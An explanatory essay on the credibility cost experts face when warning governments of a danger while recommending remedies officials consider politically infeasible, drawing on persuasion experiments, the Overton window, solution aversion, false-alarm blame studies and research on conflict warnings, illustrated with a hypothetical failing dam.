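# The credibility cost of warning of a danger and recommending measures that governments regard as unacceptable

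## What is the dilemma, and who faces it?

An expert who warns a government of a grave danger sometimes favors a remedy that the government considers unacceptable. Recommending it can damage the credibility on which the warning depends, but nobody in power may ever consider the remedy if the expert leaves it out. The problem arises in public health, conflict prevention, environmental policy and the regulation of new technology.

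Suppose an engineer advising a minister concludes that a large dam will probably fail within the year, and that only draining the reservoir would prevent it. Draining it would leave the capital short of electricity for most of a winter, and the minister has already told colleagues that no government could drain it. The engineer has to decide what to ask for when briefing the minister on Monday.

The engineer is a warner, meaning a person or body that tries to persuade decision-makers that a harm is coming and that they should act. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats warnings about armed conflict as this kind of persuasion. Its warners include analysts, diplomats, senior officials, journalists and staff of non-governmental organisations.

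The engineer claims that the dam will probably fail and recommends that the government drain the reservoir. Measurements of cracks and seepage can support the claim, but the recommendation also requires judging how much hardship in the capital is worth accepting to protect the valley, and engineering gives nobody special authority on that. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, heard the same point when they interviewed 47 climate scientists and science communicators in the United States and Britain. One told them, "We can't get 'should' from 'is'." Others described a mistake scientists make when they forget this. They brief officials, see no change in policy and conclude that the officials didn't understand, when the officials may have understood but weighed things differently.

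So the minister can consistently believe the engineer about the dam and still refuse to drain the reservoir. But the proposed remedy can make the minister doubt the danger. A minister who cannot contemplate a winter of power cuts has a motive to hope that the dam is sound. The request may also lower the minister's opinion of the engineer, because someone who proposes to black out the capital may seem to have poor judgement in general, or a long-standing bias against dams.

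### Credibility

Credibility is how far an audience believes a source. Researchers usually divide it into expertise and trustworthiness. In the typical definitions given in *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility*, expertise is a communicator's ability to know the truth about a topic, and trustworthiness is the audience's judgement of whether the communicator wants to tell that truth or slant it for selfish reasons.

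People trust scientists' competence more than their honesty. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. On a five-point scale, scientists scored 4.02 for competence and 3.58 for integrity. While 78% of respondents thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, only 57% thought most scientists honest (most of the rest chose the midpoint, and 11% thought them dishonest). Scientists who warn of a danger therefore tend to have less trust to lose on honesty than on competence, and suspicion of hidden motives damages trust in their honesty.

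Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the classic experiment on how much credibility matters, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and varied only the source named at the end. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The main analysis covered 61 students who read four articles each. Opinion moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was credible and in 6.6% when it was not. The students learned the facts about equally well in both conditions, scoring 3.36 and 3.26 out of four on a quiz. The source's effect on opinion faded over the following month, as readers came to separate what they had read from who had written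 it.

Hovland and Weiss also asked readers whether each author had been fair. Among readers of the credible sources, 78.3% of those who already agreed with the conclusion judged the author fair, compared with 57.9% of those who disagreed or had no opinion. We would expect this gap if disliking a conclusion made readers think worse of its author, but it does not prove that, because the two groups were different people.

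An experiment reported in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* gives more direct evidence. Readers rated the credibility of characters in short stories. Each character had high or low expertise and made a claim that either fitted or contradicted common knowledge. Expertise raised the ratings by 0.79 standard deviations and plausibility raised them by 1.22, so the claim affected credibility more than the speaker's qualifications did. However, only 29 participants supplied ratings, and the implausible claims contradicted things the readers knew. A call to drain a reservoir is startling but not false, so it may not harm the speaker's credibility as much.

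### Political feasibility and the Overton window

The minister's objection is that draining the reservoir is not politically feasible. Philosophers define feasibility broadly. For Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if it is one "we could actually bring about". The political scientist Yehezkel Dror gave a more practical account in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (1969). He described feasibility as an actor's ability to get policies adopted and carried out, as a probability attached to each option, and as a range of options that changes with time. On this view, calling a measure "impossible" usually means that this government is unlikely to adopt it this year.

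Perceived political feasibility is the belief, at a given time, that a government could or could not adopt a measure. The belief may be wrong in either direction. *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (Jewell and Cherp, 2019) proposes testing such beliefs by asking what burdens a measure would place on particular people, including lost votes, and whether they have the capacity to bear them. Germany's government negotiated an exit from coal and committed upwards of €40 billion to the affected communities, even though the country had looked like a poor candidate because of its sizeable mining industry and fairly young power plants. But Jewell and Cherp also complain that discussions of climate policy mistake desirability for feasibility. They judge that the measures needed to keep warming below 1.5°C would burden the relevant countries more than they can bear,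 so a minister who calls a measure infeasible may be right.

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without losing office over them. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. After Overton's death, Russell (2006) published the center's earliest account of it for general readers. He compares the policies on an issue to a yardstick standing on end, with the extremes at either end and every gradation between them. Only the policies along one stretch of the yardstick are politically possible at any time. A policy outside that stretch will fail even if it is better, because voters would punish whoever adopted it.

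Overton used schooling as his example. In Michigan in the 1980s, no politician could seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. As more people heard about them, politicians could safely support them, and in time it became risky to propose new restrictions on home schooling.

According to the Mackinac Center, Overton's claim was mainly that politicians are "more followers than they are leaders". A politician occasionally shifts the window by endorsing something outside it, but it mostly moves as society's values change. Overton concluded that a think tank should educate lawmakers and the public rather than lobby directly for policies. He devised the argument for prospective donors, who wanted to know why they should pay for a think tank when they could give to candidates. It is a model with illustrations, not a tested result. The claim that an extreme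 proposal widens the window by itself is a separate one.

The idea of the Overton window is also ambiguous in a way that matters to people who warn of a danger. In Russell's essay, voters' opinions set the window. Elsewhere, the Mackinac Center describes politicians as bound by what is popular, "or at least their sense of it". If that sense is mistaken, some policies lie outside the window only because nobody has checked what voters think of them.

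Officials use the word "impossible" for several different obstacles, and the engineer needs to find out which one the minister means:

- The measure may be technically impossible. If the outlets are too small to empty the reservoir before the spring floods, no amount of political courage will help.
- The law may forbid it. Perhaps a treaty guarantees water to a neighbouring country. Governments can change laws and renegotiate treaties, but they may not manage it within the year.
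- Voters may oppose it. Here the wording of the evidence matters, since a poll about winter power cuts that leaves out the dam does not show what people would accept to save the valley.
- Ministers and their advisers may only assume that voters oppose it. They infer this from one another and from the fact that nobody has proposed it, and so every adviser who keeps quiet adds to the apparent evidence.

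Only a technical obstacle makes the recommendation pointless. A legal barrier calls for a proposal to change the law, and if the measure is unpopular, that calls for a public argument in its favor. If the measure is only assumed to be unpopular, the sensible first step is to ask people whether they would accept it.

### The four choices

The engineer can say only that the dam is likely to fail. Some scientists think their duty ends there. One scientist whom Messling and colleagues interviewed gives public talks on climate change and leaves people to make up their own minds and vote. This keeps the warner within their expertise, but the minister may not know how to act on the warning, or may choose a remedy that cannot work. Staying silent on policy also does not guarantee a reputation for neutrality. Another interviewee found that people took such silence as support for the other side.

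Or the engineer can recommend something the minister might accept, such as lowering the water by two metres and installing sensors. Leahy and Gabe, who want governments to stop the development of artificial general intelligence, describe reasoning they often hear from people who share their fears but do not call for a halt. These people argue that the best measure is infeasible, so they should press for a feasible one. They think an extreme proposal would make officials take the feasible one less seriously, so they should be tactical in what they say, short of outright lies. But lowering the water by two metres may not save the dam, and the minister may believe that the engineer thinks it will. Leahy and Gabe call such conduct lying. A reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, so long as they do not hide their preference elsewhere.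 That is a fair defence of a campaigner, but a weaker one of an adviser, because the minister is relying on the engineer to learn what would keep the dam standing.

The third choice is to recommend draining the reservoir. The minister then knows what the engineer believes and can consider that option. But the minister may decide that the engineer exaggerates, and stop listening to the smaller proposals too. If the government does drain the reservoir, nobody will see the dam fail, and the engineer may be blamed for the winter's power shortages. People who warn of a threat can also be right about it but wrong about the remedy, and the engineer's confidence that nothing else would work may deserve more doubt than the measurements do.

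Finally, the engineer can set out several options, from doing nothing to draining the reservoir, and estimate the cost and remaining chance of failure for each. Messling and colleagues cite research suggesting that scientists can gain public trust by presenting options instead of imperatives. This compromise is attractive but not neutral, because the engineer still decides which options to list and how to describe them. A minister in a hurry may pick the cheapest option and assume the engineer endorses it because it was listed. The minister is also quite likely to ask what the engineer would do, and the engineer then has to choose again.

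### Different warners and different audiences

The risk of giving a warning depends on the warner's position. A civil servant usually advises in private and then carries out whatever the minister decides. This makes candour less risky, since a memo that proposes an unthinkable measure embarrasses nobody as long as it stays confidential. If there is a penalty, it is exclusion from later meetings, whereas going public may end a career. A civil servant who leaves an option out may also do more harm than an outsider would, because nobody else may have both the data and the minister's attention.

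Academic advisers can publish what they like and keep their posts if a minister drops them. They worry more about losing the trust of fellow scientists, who judge whether their research is sound. This was the main concern about credibility that Messling and colleagues heard in their interviews. Many of the younger interviewees wanted to speak out more but feared for their careers, and some planned to wait until they were established. Interviewees also worried about going outside their field, which recommendations nearly always require because they involve economics, law or politics. Saying that they spoke only as citizens did not help much, because audiences still saw them as scientists.

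A campaign group depends on members and donors, who may well prefer a bold demand to a cautious one. It often has little access to officials and so little to lose by offending them, although a group that has spent years winning access has more to lose. Officials may discount what a campaign group tells them because they expect it to campaign.

Employees of a company whose product is the source of the danger may know more about it than any outsider, but they may also have signed confidentiality agreements, and the measure they think necessary might close the business. Leahy and Gabe, writing as opponents, accuse safety-minded people of hiding their views to keep their ties with AI companies and seem reasonable to politicians. Another reader asked whether most of the staff actually believed that AI progress should stop. That question is worth asking about any charge of self-censorship, because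 some people who do not recommend a drastic measure do not think it necessary.

The audiences differ too. Officials will want to know whether they could carry out the measure, and legislators whether they could defend it at an election. The public is more tolerant of scientists who take a position than many scientists fear. In the survey by Cologna and colleagues, only 23% of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, although conservative and right-leaning people were less supportive of scientists' involvement in policy. But the question was about policies in general, and people who favour advocacy by scientists may still object to a scientist who wants their heating turned off. If the engineer publicly called for the reservoir to be drained, people living below the dam could see the engineer as a hero, while people in the capital saw a crank and other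 engineers argued over whether the measurements justified the call.

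## Does an unacceptable remedy make people doubt the warning?

An unacceptable remedy sometimes makes people doubt the warning, but most experiments on scientists' credibility have found little or no loss, and some recommendations have raised it. An unwelcome remedy can weaken a warning in four ways. The audience may suspect a hidden agenda, or decide that the warner has poor judgement. People may deny the problem because they dislike the remedy, even if they think no worse of the warner. If the danger frightens them and they see no remedy they could use, they may stop thinking about it.

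### Suspicion of a hidden agenda

The minister in the dam example cannot observe the engineer's motives and has to infer them from the engineer's recommendation. Suppose the minister initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineer is impartial and a 20% chance that the engineer is a partisan who has always wanted the dam gone. Suppose also that impartial engineers in this position would recommend draining the reservoir 20% of the time, and partisans 60% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate the inference.

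Out of 100 such engineers, 80 are impartial, and 16 of those recommend draining. Of the 20 partisans, 12 recommend it. So 16 of the 28 engineers who recommend draining are impartial, and the minister's trust should fall from 80% to about 57%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, because multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 1 by the ratio of the two rates, 20% to 60%, gives odds of 4 to 3.

The same recommendation can also raise trust. Suppose the minister worries that the engineer helped to build the dam and wants to protect its reputation. Partisans with that motive would recommend draining the reservoir only 5% of the time, because it runs against their interest. Only one of the 20 partisans would then recommend it, alongside the same 16 impartial engineers, so trust rises to about 94%. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) summarise earlier persuasion research,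 which found that people distrust communicators who seem self-interested and can come to trust those who argue against their own interests.

On this reasoning, a drastic remedy reduces trust only if partisans would propose it more often than impartial experts would. The audience's initial trust matters too. A minister who began only 50% sure of the engineer's impartiality would end up 25% sure in the first case. Many audiences start out suspicious. *There is not one public*, a 2026 study of scientists' credibility in the United States, cites a 2016 Pew Research Center report in which only 23% of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. In *They never appear on TV*, a 2025 survey in South Africa and Germany, one respondent distrusted well-known scientists because "they usually push government agendas".

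Lower trust in the engineer then weakens the warning. Suppose the minister would put the chance of the dam failing at 90% after a warning from an impartial engineer, and at 10% after a warning from a partisan one. If the minister is 80% sure the engineer is impartial, the estimate is 74%. It drops to about 56% if the minister is only 57% sure, and rises to about 85% if the minister is 94% sure.

This calculation probably overstates the damage, because it treats the recommendation only as evidence about the engineer. Impartial engineers are more likely to recommend draining a reservoir when the cracks are bad, so a minister who still thinks the engineer is probably impartial should take the recommendation as a sign that the danger is serious.

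Warners are also tempted to leave the remedy out because doing so can make them more trusted. In the first case, 72 of the 100 engineers do not recommend draining the reservoir, and 64 of those 72 are impartial. Keeping quiet about draining therefore raises the probability that an engineer is impartial from 80% to about 89%. But partisans can work this out too, and once they start keeping quiet, silence is weaker evidence of impartiality.

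Audiences do not always object to persuasion. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some readers to believe that most climate scientists aim to inform the public and others that most aim to persuade it. A persuasive message raised trust among readers who expected persuasion and lowered it among those who expected information. If that result holds generally, an engineer who openly asks for the reservoir to be drained should lose less trust than one who seems to slip the request into a technical briefing.

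Competitors have particular reason to suspect each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses two rival AI companies, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each company decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A company benefits if its rival slows down, so the rival may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the risk. In the dam example's terms, the "partisan" rate is high because a company might want to send an alarming message whether or not it had found anything.

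The model has two main results. The first is a trap in which both companies, fearing they will lose their place in the race, require too high a level of risk before they will act, so even compelling warnings do not lead them to act together. The second is that a company can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe. Warnings are most credible when the company receiving them is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. These theoretical results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real companies.

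### Doubts about the warner's judgement

The minister may think the engineer sincere and still doubt their judgement. *‘Follow the science’*, a 2024 study of popular trust in scientific experts during the coronavirus pandemic, tested many attributes of scientists at once. It found that scientists' perceived competence, including the perceived accuracy of their predictions, was central to whether respondents trusted them.

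The calculation for hidden agendas also applies to competence. If sensible engineers rarely recommend draining a reservoir and foolish ones often do, the recommendation is evidence that the engineer is foolish. But restoring trust in an engineer's competence takes different evidence. Arguing against their own interest shows that an engineer is sincere, which doesn't help if the minister already believes that but doubts their judgement. The minister would learn more from the engineer's past predictions, or from a second team that had measured the dam independently.

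The engineer can also lose credibility by making a mistake outside their own field. If the engineer is wrong about the capital's power supply, people who understand it may start to doubt the measurements of the cracks, even though the mistake has no bearing on those measurements.

### Solution aversion

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem is real because one dislikes the proposed remedy. It can occur even when people have no objection to whoever gives the warning. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed it as one reason why Republicans in the United States are more sceptical of environmental science than Democrats. They suggested that many Republicans object mainly to the usual remedies, such as taxes and regulation, and are therefore reluctant to accept the science.

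In the best-known experiment in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some participants then evaluated a carbon tax or another form of government regulation as a response, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology. Only 22% of the Republicans who considered regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who considered the free-market policy. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

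Campbell and Kay found a similar reaction among liberals when they studied violent home break-ins. People who supported gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed solution involved looser gun laws instead of tighter ones. This suggests that solution aversion is not limited to conservatives or to climate change, and that who denies a problem should depend on whom the remedy threatens.

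The gap of 33 percentage points is very large, but it comes from a small sample. The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, and the climate experiment split its Republicans between two versions of the policy, so each percentage is based on a few dozen people at most. Duke University reported that the researchers wanted further work with larger samples and more specific methods. Campbell and Kay interpret the result as motivated disbelief, but a Republican who read about a carbon tax may instead have inferred that the temperature figure came from someone on the left and discounted it for that reason. A warner could reduce this suspicion of a hidden agenda by citing a source the reader trusts. Pure solution aversion would be harder to overcome, because the reader would still dislike the tax.

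The experiment suggests that a minister might be more willing to believe the engineer's warning about the cracks if the briefing also included a remedy the minister found acceptable. It does not show that leaving out the unwelcome remedy would work, because everyone in the experiment considered some policy. A minister who hears only about the cracks can also probably guess what the engineer would like to do about them.

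### Fear without a usable response

A frightening warning can also fail because people see nothing they can do. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when this happens. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) describes two judgements people make when they hear about a danger.

People who hear a warning first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they pay no further attention. If it seems serious, they then judge what Witte calls efficacy, which is whether the recommended response would work and whether they are capable of carrying it out. If the message does not cover efficacy, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs.

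People who think they can deal with the threat try to control the danger. Witte's example is someone who learns they are at risk of skin cancer and starts using sunscreen. Those who feel helpless try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or deciding that the message is an attempt to manipulate them. At what Witte calls the critical point, perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. Beyond that point, a more alarming warning makes people less likely to act on it.

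Political impossibility affects one half of efficacy, the belief that the measure can be carried out. The minister may accept that emptying the reservoir would prevent the flood but be sure that no government could do it. On Witte's account, a more frightening description of the flood would then make matters worse. But a warning with no remedy has the same problem, because it leaves the minister still believing that nothing can be done. A minor measure may not help either. The minister could lower the water by two metres, but this provides little efficacy if the minister doubts that it would save the dam.

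After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, Witte writes, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% asked about prevention and the effects of radioactivity. The opposite problem arose with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Most Americans ignored the government's advice to test for it because they did not feel threatened, even though testing was cheap, no industry objected to dealing with radon, and no jobs were lost. A remedy that nobody objects to is therefore not enough to make people heed a warning.

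Witte developed the theory mainly from research on how individuals respond to frightening messages, often about their health. Unlike people deciding whether to wear sunscreen, ministers have staff who can look for other options, and they may have to answer for the danger whether or not they want to think about it. The theory offers a plausible explanation of why an official might avoid a subject, but these examples do not test it on officials.

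### How much credibility do scientists lose?

Several experiments have measured how recommending policies affects scientists' credibility. In one of the best known, run in the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed each participant a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. Krisch's *The Science of Science Advocacy* gives the sample as 1,235 Americans.

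*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists six versions of the post. In the mildest, Wilson reported a recent scientific finding. In others he discussed the risks of climate change, set out the pros and cons of different proposals, or called for action without saying what kind. In the last two he backed a specific measure, either limiting carbon dioxide emissions from coal-burning power plants or building more nuclear plants. Wilson's credibility suffered only when he endorsed nuclear power, and according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, it suffered only slightly.

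The coal result shows that a scientist can endorse a specific, contested policy without a measurable loss of credibility, but this was an easy test. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that participants never saw the interview in which Wilson made his case, and that they rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Wilson also fit the stereotype of a scientist as an older white man, which may have given him more freedom than other scientists have. Conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, whether or not he recommended anything.

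Beall and colleagues, who included Kotcher, then tested whether the controversy lies in the topic or in the remedy. In late 2015 they randomly assigned 2,453 American adults to read one of twelve short newspaper pieces by the same fictional Dr Wilson, on flu, severe weather, climate change or marijuana. Wilson either only described the danger, or also proposed a mild measure or a controversial one. Participants then rated him on nine qualities, such as expertise, honesty and concern for society, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 8.

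The table shows how far each recommendation moved Wilson's score compared with the piece that only described the danger. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level. The figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which they published after finding errors in their cleaned data. The correction changed several numbers but not the conclusions.

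| Topic | Mild measure | Change | Controversial measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38* |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28* | Limits on coastal development | +0.26* |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30* | Binding climate regulation | −0.01 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medicinal marijuana | −0.17 |

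Only the flu mandate clearly reduced Wilson's credibility, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The climate regulation, which limited coastal development, increased it. Controversy does not explain this difference well, because participants rated the two measures almost equally controversial (3.64 for the flu mandate and 3.51 for the climate regulation, on a five-point scale). The researchers suggest that a compulsory injection affects everyone personally, whereas most people do not own land on the coast. If they are right, warners lose the most credibility when they recommend a remedy that burdens their audience, as cutting off electricity would burden people in the capital.

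The study also provides evidence about hidden agendas. Readers of the article with the flu mandate were more inclined than readers of the plain warning to think that Wilson had political motives, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. But readers who suspected political motives did not rate him as less credible once the researchers controlled for the other motives readers saw in him. His credibility fell mainly because readers were less inclined to think he wanted to serve and inform the public. Readers who thought he wanted to persuade them did not rate him as less credible, and on flu and climate change they rated him as slightly more credible. This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers could randomly assign the articles but not what readers thought of Wilson's motives.

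Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which the author, a professor, told everyone to get rid of their tiles and mentioned having removed his own. The advocate scored slightly higher on credibility, though average scores in every version lay between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. Advocacy also polarised readers slightly. Those who cared little about climate change found the advocate less credible than the neutral author, while those who cared a lot found him more credible. Few people object to garden plants, and the professor had followed his own advice, so the experiment is weak evidence about harsh remedies. But it suggests that a small average effect can hide a loss of credibility among sceptics, who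 may be the people the warner most needs to convince.

Activism seems to damage scientists' credibility more consistently than recommending a policy does. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) had Americans read about two environmental scientists, one of whom was an activist. In the first study, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public talks and interviews. Participants considered the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The researchers put the effect at 0.15 standard deviations. In the second study, with 636 participants, police had arrested the activist for helping to block a railway line. Participants again saw the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and also trusted the activist's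 whole field less.

In the first of these comparisons, the two scientists differed in more than their activism. The non-activist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", while the activist admitted to seeing no strong divide between research and politics. Some of the penalty may therefore be for disclaiming neutrality rather than for going to rallies. The studies also varied how the scientists behaved, not how drastic a policy they wanted. Their results for activists may not apply to someone who recommends an extreme measure in a conventional way, such as an engineer who quietly tells a minister to drain the reservoir.

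None of these experiments tested a remedy that the audience believed no government could adopt. Compulsory flu shots and new nuclear plants are controversial, but an American legislator could propose either one. A measure that seems impossible might provoke less anger, because nobody expects to have to live with it, or it might make the scientist look naive.

The experiments also measured ordinary people's reactions to one short message, usually with nobody arguing against it. Outside the laboratory, opponents would attack the engineer, journalists would shorten the argument to a headline, and the engineer might have to repeat the recommendation for years. Officials may react differently from the public because they would have to carry out the remedy and take the blame for it. Their own accounts of unwelcome advice are better evidence of how they react. Finally, most of the experiments measured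 what people thought of the scientist, and a minister might think somewhat less of the engineer but still send someone to inspect the dam.

### Blame for false alarms

People who warn of a danger can lose credibility even if nobody objects to their remedy, because the harm they predicted may not occur. This loss of credibility usually comes later than the loss from recommending something unwelcome. If an engineer warns that a dam will fail within a year, a minister can dismiss the proposed remedy immediately, but nobody can blame the engineer for a false alarm until the year has passed and the dam is still standing.

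Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants on how fear of this blame affects people's willingness to warn. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. People who would have to warn under their own names rated their likelihood of doing so at 4.56 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.25 for people who could warn anonymously.

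If the 5% estimate is correct, the virus will usually not appear, so the expert has reason to worry about looking wrong even though the warning was justified. Caviola and colleagues tested whether the low probability causes this worry by asking 539 Americans about a storm. Some read that the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others read that it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. Participants feared blame more when the storm was unlikely, and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously.

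People with more influence were also more wary of warning about an unlikely but severe risk than about a likely but smaller one. The researchers asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine warning their town of a financial loss in a newspaper article. The policymakers more strongly preferred to be anonymous when the loss was a 1% chance of $100 million than when it was a 99% chance of $1 million, although the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In aSurvey of 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, participants were asked to treat two AI risks as equally important to prepare for. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for warning of the unlikely but major risk and 2.96 for the likely but smaller one.

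People judge warners by how things turn out, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. Study participants considered a warning less justified if the harm had not occurred, even though the warner could not have known this in advance. Caviola and colleagues also found the bias in a sample of judges and lawyers, whose profession requires them to assess decisions by what people knew at the time.

People who raise a false alarm probably face more blame if the remedy they recommended was expensive. Participants expected people to accuse them of wasting society's resources as well as of being alarmist, and a winter without electricity is a more obvious waste than a few sensors. The virus experiment does not show how large this effect is, because every participant considered the same $10 billion vaccine. It does show that blame for a false alarm is hard to separate in practice from objections to the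 remedy. An engineer who hesitates to recommend draining the reservoir may fear the minister's reaction to the proposal, the public's reaction if the dam turns out to have been sound, or both.

People were much more willing to warn of an unlikely danger when others had already done so, because they would not be alone if it didn't happen. The first person to warn takes the greatest risk. In a simulation, Caviola and colleagues showed that one person who thinks the danger especially likely, or cares less about their reputation, can start a cascade of warnings by making it safer for the next person to speak.

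When a danger had not materialised, participants also trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said how likely it was. An engineer who says that the dam has a 5% chance of failing is therefore better protected if it survives. But giving the probability may make the remedy harder to defend, because the minister can ask why the capital should lose power for a danger that will probably not happen.

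## How do officials treat warnings that come with unwelcome recommendations?

Officials seem to reject unwelcome recommendations mainly for conflicting with existing policy. The warner's reputation may also suffer, but in two well-documented cases, Rwanda in 1994 and the atomic bomb in 1944, people whom officials trusted more made much the same request and were also refused. The evidence comes from interviews, intelligence agencies' working rules and historical records. Unlike the experiments on scientists' credibility, it covers real decisions, but it rarely separates the effect of the recommendation from other influences on officials' response.

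### Warnings as attempts to persuade

The political scientist Christoph Meyer doubted a common assumption in research on preventing wars, that governments receive good warnings but lack the will to act on them. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that he had noticed how often media coverage of disasters claimed leaders had ignored excellent warnings. He wondered whether these accounts exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is for officials to decide whom to believe.

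*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats the gap between warning and response as a problem of persuasion, an argument Meyer and his co-authors later developed at length in *Warning about War*. On their account, a persuasive warning has to claim that violence is likely (knowledge), that it matters to the recipient (relevance), and that the recipient should act (action). An official can accept the claim about violence and still reject the claim about action, as the minister may do with the dam.

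For the book, Meyer and colleagues compared the United States, Britain and Germany with the United Nations (UN), the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They studied in depth Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. All six governments and organisations had committed themselves to preventing conflict, so *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019), the chapter on officials who warn their own superiors, calls this a "best-case design". A warner who fails to persuade them would probably do no better with a government without that commitment.

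The researchers also studied groups that warn governments from outside. *Outside-In Warnings* (2019), the chapter on non-governmental organisations (NGOs), draws on interviews with 154 people who worked for NGOs and think tanks, and on another 127 interviews with foreign affairs journalists and with officials. The researchers also analysed the public warnings that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the International Crisis Group issued in six conflicts, and surveyed analysts and officials who receive such warnings.

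In the summary of their concluding chapter, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, name six factors that matter most:

- how difficult the particular conflict is to diagnose
- how much a government has at stake politically in the country concerned
- the abilities and credibility of the warners inside the government or organisation
- how far a small group of highly capable and credible outsiders takes up the issue
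- how many other problems compete for officials' attention
- the biases of policies that officials already follow

The content of the recommendation is not on this list, but it could still matter if proposing such a measure lowers the warner's credibility with officials, or if the measure would reverse existing policy. The minister who has already told colleagues that no government could drain the reservoir has a policy to defend, and would resist the engineer's request even if the engineer's reputation were perfect.

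The summary also reports that most of the analysis officials received was not clearly presented as a warning. The warning was often hedged, opaque or buried in routine reporting. So before blaming a warning's failure on an unwelcome recommendation, we should check that officials received a clear warning.

### What the researchers advise about recommendations

In the abstract of *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) advise organisations that cannot offer credible prescriptions to concentrate on high-quality reporting. Good reporting would enhance their credibility, while weak prescriptions would damage it. For example, a human rights group may be able to document killings in a province without knowing how many troops could stop them or how those troops would get there. If it demands a particular deployment and gets the logistics wrong, officials may take its reports of the killings less seriously.

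This advice concerns whether an organisation can work out what should be done, not what to do with a recommendation that is sound but unwelcome. Meyer (2020) addresses that problem in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*. He writes that the best warnings include recommendations officials can act on immediately, ideally as a range of options, but that warners can undermine their own credibility by proposing measures considered politically unfeasible. He calls this a dilemma and argues that warners need to resist a narrow understanding of what is feasible and sometimes push for a wider range of options.

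Meyer does not say how large the loss of credibility is. His example is Britain's early pandemic planning, in which advisers did not at first examine lockdowns in depth because they seemed inconceivable there. The example does not show anyone losing credibility for proposing a lockdown. His claim about this loss is best taken as an informed judgement, based on years of interviewing warners and their audiences.

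Meyer's account of how officials respond to warnings makes the credibility penalty plausible. He argues that experts rarely encounter warnings and judge them by their evidence and methods, whereas officials hear them constantly, usually with requests for more spending, and are trained to look for the interest behind a claim. Officials are therefore prone to see a warning as politically biased or as an attempt to manipulate them.

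The most effective warners in the research tended to know the decision-makers personally, understand what they cared about, and have a good record of earlier analysis. They were also willing to take some professional risks and tended to share the decision-makers' broad political outlook. Someone who shares a government's outlook is less likely to think of a drastic measure that the government finds unthinkable, and may seem to have abandoned that outlook by proposing one. But such a person would probably lose less credibility by proposing such a measure than a stranger would. The research does not establish which effect is larger. Trusted insiders may also have been more effective partly because officials give them easier messages to deliver.

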